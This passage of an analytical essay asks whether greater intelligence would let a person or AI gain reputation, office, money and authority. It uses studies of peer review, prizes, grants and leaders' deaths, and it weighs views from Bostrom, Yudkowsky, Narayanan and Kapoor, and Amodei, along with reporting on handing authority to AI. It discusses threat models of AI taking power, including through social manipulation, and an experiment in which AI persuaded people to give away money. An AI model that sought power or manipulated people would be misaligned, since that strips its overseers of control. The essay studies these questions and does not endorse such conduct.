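Studies of people cover a fairly narrow range of ability, and a curve that fits inside that range may be badly wrong outside it. For example, three curves for leadership all rise just above the group's average but diverge far above it. In the simplest version of Simonton's theory, which counts only how many people the leader surpasses, support rises and then levels off, with everyone accepting the leader. In the version with followers and critics, support rises and then falls toward zero, until hardly anyone can follow the leader. The quadratic curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted falls without limit after its peak. The slopes they report would place a leader with an IQ of 200 nearly ten standard deviations below the best rating, which is too low to take seriously.

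The second prediction depends on Simonton's assumption that a very intelligent leader who simplified a message would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could explain things at each listener's level without giving offence, the gap in understanding would no longer limit support. An AI system that talks to each person separately might do this more easily than someone addressing a meeting, but we cannot tell from the managers' ratings whether it would.

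Tests also have ceilings. Nobody can score more than 42 at the olympiad, so a far more able mind would get the same result as the best contestants, and we could not infer from the gain per point how much more mathematics it could do. A weak link between intelligence and performance can mislead in the opposite direction. Antonakis and colleagues point out that intelligence cannot explain differences among successful chief executives if nearly all of them have plenty of it. Similarly, the lack of a link among 94 store managers whom a firm had already selected is little evidence about a manager far more intelligent than any of them.

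Machines also differ from people in ways that vary little among the people studied. A highly intelligent person still reads and writes at about human speed and can attend only one meeting at a time. People who do well on one test of ability also tend to do well on others. That is less safe to assume of AI systems, which beat experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal but did little better than chance when judging research proposals.

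Persuasion is the only case here in which researchers could test whether a human pattern holds slightly beyond the human range. The highest of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 percentage points, well below the AI's 13.9. But after they controlled for the number of factual claims, being an AI made no detectable difference, so the pattern found among people held at least this far.

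That pattern is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12, a threefold difference that was associated with a gain of 4.2 percentage points. Tripling the number again, to about 110 claims, should add about another 4 points. At the AI's usual density, that would take nearly 6,000 words, more than most people can read in a typical 14-minute conversation. Reading speed would then limit how many claims the persuader could make, and a more intelligent one could do better only by choosing more carefully which facts to include.

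## What reputation and office add, and whether intelligence can win them

The people in Hackenburg's experiments were talking to strangers, so they could judge only the words. Szilard and Gardner dealt with officials who also cared whose name was on the letter or the report. To measure what a name adds, researchers have to change the name and keep the work the same.

### The same paper under two names

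Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this with a finance paper that two people at the same university had written together. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The cleanest comparison comes from 313 reports by reviewers who had agreed to read the paper before they saw any name:

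| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers gave Smith's version better marks even for its organisation, figures and tables, which they could see for themselves, and not only for the parts nobody can easily check, where a laureate's name might reasonably count as a sign of quality. The experiment used only one paper, so the gap may be different in other fields. The penalty for Inoua's name was smaller when the invitation mentioned him, because the reviewers who still accepted were more lenient, but Smith's advantage was large either way.

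Such an advantage compounds when a project needs approval from several gatekeepers. If each one refuses independently at the rates in the table, the same proposal gets past two gatekeepers 60% of the time under Smith's name and 12% of the time under Inoua's. It gets past four 36% of the time under Smith's name and about 1% under Inoua's. Real gatekeepers talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent, but a project can face many more than four. Atlas had 42 reviewing authorities before Schriever's committee cut the number to 10.

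### Prizes and grants

A prize changes a scientist's reputation but not the papers the scientist has already written. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints a small number of life scientists as investigators, which is a great honour. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, matched each paper that these scientists had published before their appointment with one from the same journal and year, with the same early citations, by someone who had won a lesser award. According to MIT News, the published version of the study used 3,636 pairs and found that the appointment raised citations by 12%.

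The increase was largest for papers from the year just before the appointment. Over the next ten years, these received about 24 more citations than their matches, which averaged 68. The effect was about twice as large in less prestigious journals and was concentrated in papers on new topics, so reputation mattered most when readers had little other evidence of a paper's quality.

That may also explain why this effect is much smaller than the one in the reviewing experiment. Readers of a published paper know that a journal has accepted it and can see who else has cited it, while a reviewer has to judge it before either has happened. The difference in status was smaller too, because the scientists in the comparison group had also won prizes. An official who heard about a jet engine in 1930 or a uranium bomb in 1940 was in the reviewer's position.

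Grants bring not only money but also reputation. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 and ranks applicants by score. Applicants just above and below the cut-off were nearly identical, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding, a difference of about €180,000. The winners' publications and citations were no better than the losers', so the first grant had not visibly improved their research.

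Some of the gap came from the losers' own decisions, since only 40% of them applied for the next grant, against 59% of the winners. Overall, 10% of the losers and 26% of the winners got one, so the success rates among those who applied were about 25% and 44%. That difference looks like favouritism towards previous winners, although the first grant may also have given them more time to write a good proposal.

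Other funders seem to favour past winners much less. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis for 14 programmes in Europe and North America. About 20% of narrow winners won a later grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. Winners applied more often, but having won before did not raise their review scores. The Dutch figures are therefore probably near the top of the range. Both studies suggest that a refusal does harm partly by discouraging the applicant, as it did when Whittle let his patent lapse.

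### What a death takes away

In these studies, a person's standing changes a little. An unexpected death removes a person's ability and standing together, and the pattern of losses that follows gives some idea of which mattered.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died early and suddenly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how similar their research was to the star's than on how close they were to the star. MIT News reports that output fell more sharply the more a collaborator's field overlapped with the star's. This suggests that collaborators missed the star's ideas more than the star's influence, since losing a patron who could get papers published and grants approved should have hurt the people closest to the star most.

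In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected who published in their fields. The stars' collaborators published less in the field afterwards. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders had apparently been staying away while the star was alive. Few of the stars held posts that let them block papers or grants, so the deterrent was mostly their reputation and the loyalty of their allies.

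An eminent scientist can therefore speed up one line of work and slow down its rivals, so an estimate of acceleration that counts only the speedup will be too high. Rhodes and Hansen made a similar complaint about Teller and the Super.

The best evidence on the effect of office concerns heads of government. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of their departures did not depend on the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. They found this effect in autocracies but not in democracies.

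Who holds an office therefore seems to matter a great deal when the office has few checks and much less when it has many. Vannevar Bush could get a decision from Roosevelt in ten minutes, while Schriever had to take his budget to a committee that could send it back. The study does not show that the better leaders were more intelligent, since growth could also depend on their honesty, caution or choice of advisers.

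### Three views of what intelligence can obtain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky think a sufficiently intelligent person or machine could acquire reputation and office. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists skills that a far more intelligent system might have, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He argues that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other skills.

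In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky similarly objected that people use "intelligence" to mean book learning and then say that success also requires charisma, even though charisma comes from the brain too. In his sense of the word, an engineer who cannot get a reply from a ministry lacks part of intelligence. His best evidence is that humans control what happens to chimpanzees despite being weaker, and that human minds invented every office, bank and government that might now obstruct an AI.

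One weakness of that comparison is that people gained their power over other animals together, over thousands of generations. A clever person born alone in a forest would have had little of it. Differences among people also give less support to the idea that intelligence wins power. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), found that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company had scored in the top 17% on the army's intelligence test. But hardly any of the men who scored that high run large companies. Yudkowsky would answer that the whole human range is narrow compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to a person. So a lot depends on whether the gap between people and future AI will be more like the gap between two people or the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

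The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting them, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits and rules. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners rebuilt the buildings and reorganised the work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should worry about an AI's power rather than its intelligence, and that institutions can limit that power however capable the AI becomes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical for similar reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they reject the idea that AI could produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

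The historical cases give Narayanan and Kapoor a good deal of support. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum was correct from the start, but it took about eighteen months to reach Roosevelt. Some newer evidence is less favourable. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiment with the £1 bonus, AI got people to give away more of their own money than professional canvassers did. The sums were tiny and the cause was a good one, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction. Adoption can also be quick where nobody outside has to agree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September, though a software company that makes the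 AI is about the easiest possible case for adoption.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these two in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the economist's question of how much more output one extra unit of something brings, and asks it about intelligence. He lists five things that limit the return:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and machines run at a certain rate.
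- Some questions cannot be answered without data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent mind could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but ran into regulation and fear.
- Physical laws cannot be broken at all.

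Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and then loosen, as intelligence makes it possible to get around all of them except the last. For example, a better experiment may need less data. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten times. By the critical path formula, that speed-up is possible only if the steps that intelligence cannot shorten take up no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now.

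Amodei sells AI, so he has reasons to be optimistic about it, but his list shows where the three positions differ. All three could agree that physical laws will still apply and that data takes time to collect. They disagree about the constraints that people impose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat these as another obstacle that intelligence can deal with, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep them in place. Examining each way of getting past these constraints separately helps narrow the disagreement.

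### Names, offices, results and money

The quickest way to get standing is to borrow it, as Szilard did with Einstein's signature. Huber and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of a borrowed name, because Inoua had written the paper with the laureate whose name replaced his. Intelligence helps here because the person lending the name is often an expert. Einstein followed Szilard's reasoning at once, and Tizard could judge Whittle's engine when the bank's investors could not. But people can refuse to lend their names, and a borrowed name may secure only a hearing, as Szilard found in 1945. An AI can already borrow a name easily, because its user can sign what it produces.

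Winning an office is slower. Judging by the Swedish figures, ability seems to help, but mostly up to a level that many people reach. Beyond that level, a candidate needs the support of someone with the power to appoint them. Bradbury would not put Teller in charge of Mike, although he never doubted that Teller was brilliant. Rickover and Bush avoided this problem by shaping the offices they went on to hold, which took political skill and several years. Laws also reserve most public offices for people, so an AI could advise a minister but not become one. If the Burja–Lerangis thesis is right, an adviser's influence would be unreliable no matter how good the advice was.

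People need no reputation to be believed when anyone can check their results. Lean checks a proof the same way whether its author is unknown or famous. The citation study is consistent with this, since the prize added least where readers already had good evidence about a paper. Of the ways to be believed, this is the one that extra intelligence helps most directly, but proving a result does not give its author the right to decide anything.

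A long record of correct results can earn someone a reputation, though, and people then trust them on subjects where nobody has checked their judgment. Von Neumann's mathematics was a good reason to trust his forecast about bombs, but not his fears about Soviet missiles. Something similar seems to be happening with AI, although being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence of being able to govern. After Anthropic's breakthrough in mathematics, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society.

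Money is the most flexible of the four. It can pay for calculation, staff and laboratories, and a customer who can test a product has little reason to care who made it. Raising money is harder than earning it because investors have to pay before there is anything to test, which is why Whittle's bank wanted Tizard's letter. But money can't buy everything, and in 1947 no private company could have bought the fuel for a submarine reactor without the Atomic Energy Commission's consent. The money an AI earns normally goes to its owner. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, so a more capable Claude would make Anthropic's shareholders richer before it gave Claude any control over spending.

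### Being handed authority

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly worry about an AI that takes power for itself, but people could also choose to give power to AI. In October 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry largely expects machines to take over running companies and governments, which he called a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, met an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not want AI to rule but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He thought AI rule would be much better than everyone dying.

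*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported a more welcoming attitude at Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. According to the article, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

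Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished an AI that governs society, which he opposes, from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

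Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit the distinction he drew, although The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address them. A passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* is the hardest to fit. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Amodei offered this only as one possibility, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

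The dispute is weak evidence of what any one company intends, because the report on Anthropic relied on unnamed sources and everyone who spoke for a company was competing for customers and public approval. It is better evidence that people close to the technology think AI could gain authority without trickery. Those quoted expected people to hand decisions over to an AI because it made better ones, without it needing a borrowed name or an election victory.

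The argument from self-driving cars works best for decisions that people make millions of times, with results that show up quickly. People can count accidents per mile, so they don't have to take the car's ability on trust. Truman's decision about the hydrogen bomb happened once, and historians still disagree about whether it was right. No record of similar decisions could show that an AI would have chosen better. People would have to rely on the AI's reputation for such decisions, and reputation is subject to the errors that the reviewing experiment revealed.

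It may also be hard to give AI tasks while keeping it out of government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how authority could pass to AI without anyone choosing the overall result. A company that keeps people in a job that AI does better loses business to one that uses AI, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. Institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would shrink with each replacement. If this is right, the institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe would still set the pace, but competition would push them to move fast. The forecast's weak point is its assumption that governments could not agree to slow down. They have sometimes agreed to do so with weapons, though Bush could not get even a test ban in 1952.

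The companies' proposed safeguards reflect different views of what gives an AI power. Amodei relies mainly on democratic control and on human supervision of AI that builds other AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further, calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". There would be little reason for such limits if rules about who may decide could contain any level of intelligence. In that respect, OpenAI's position is closer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.
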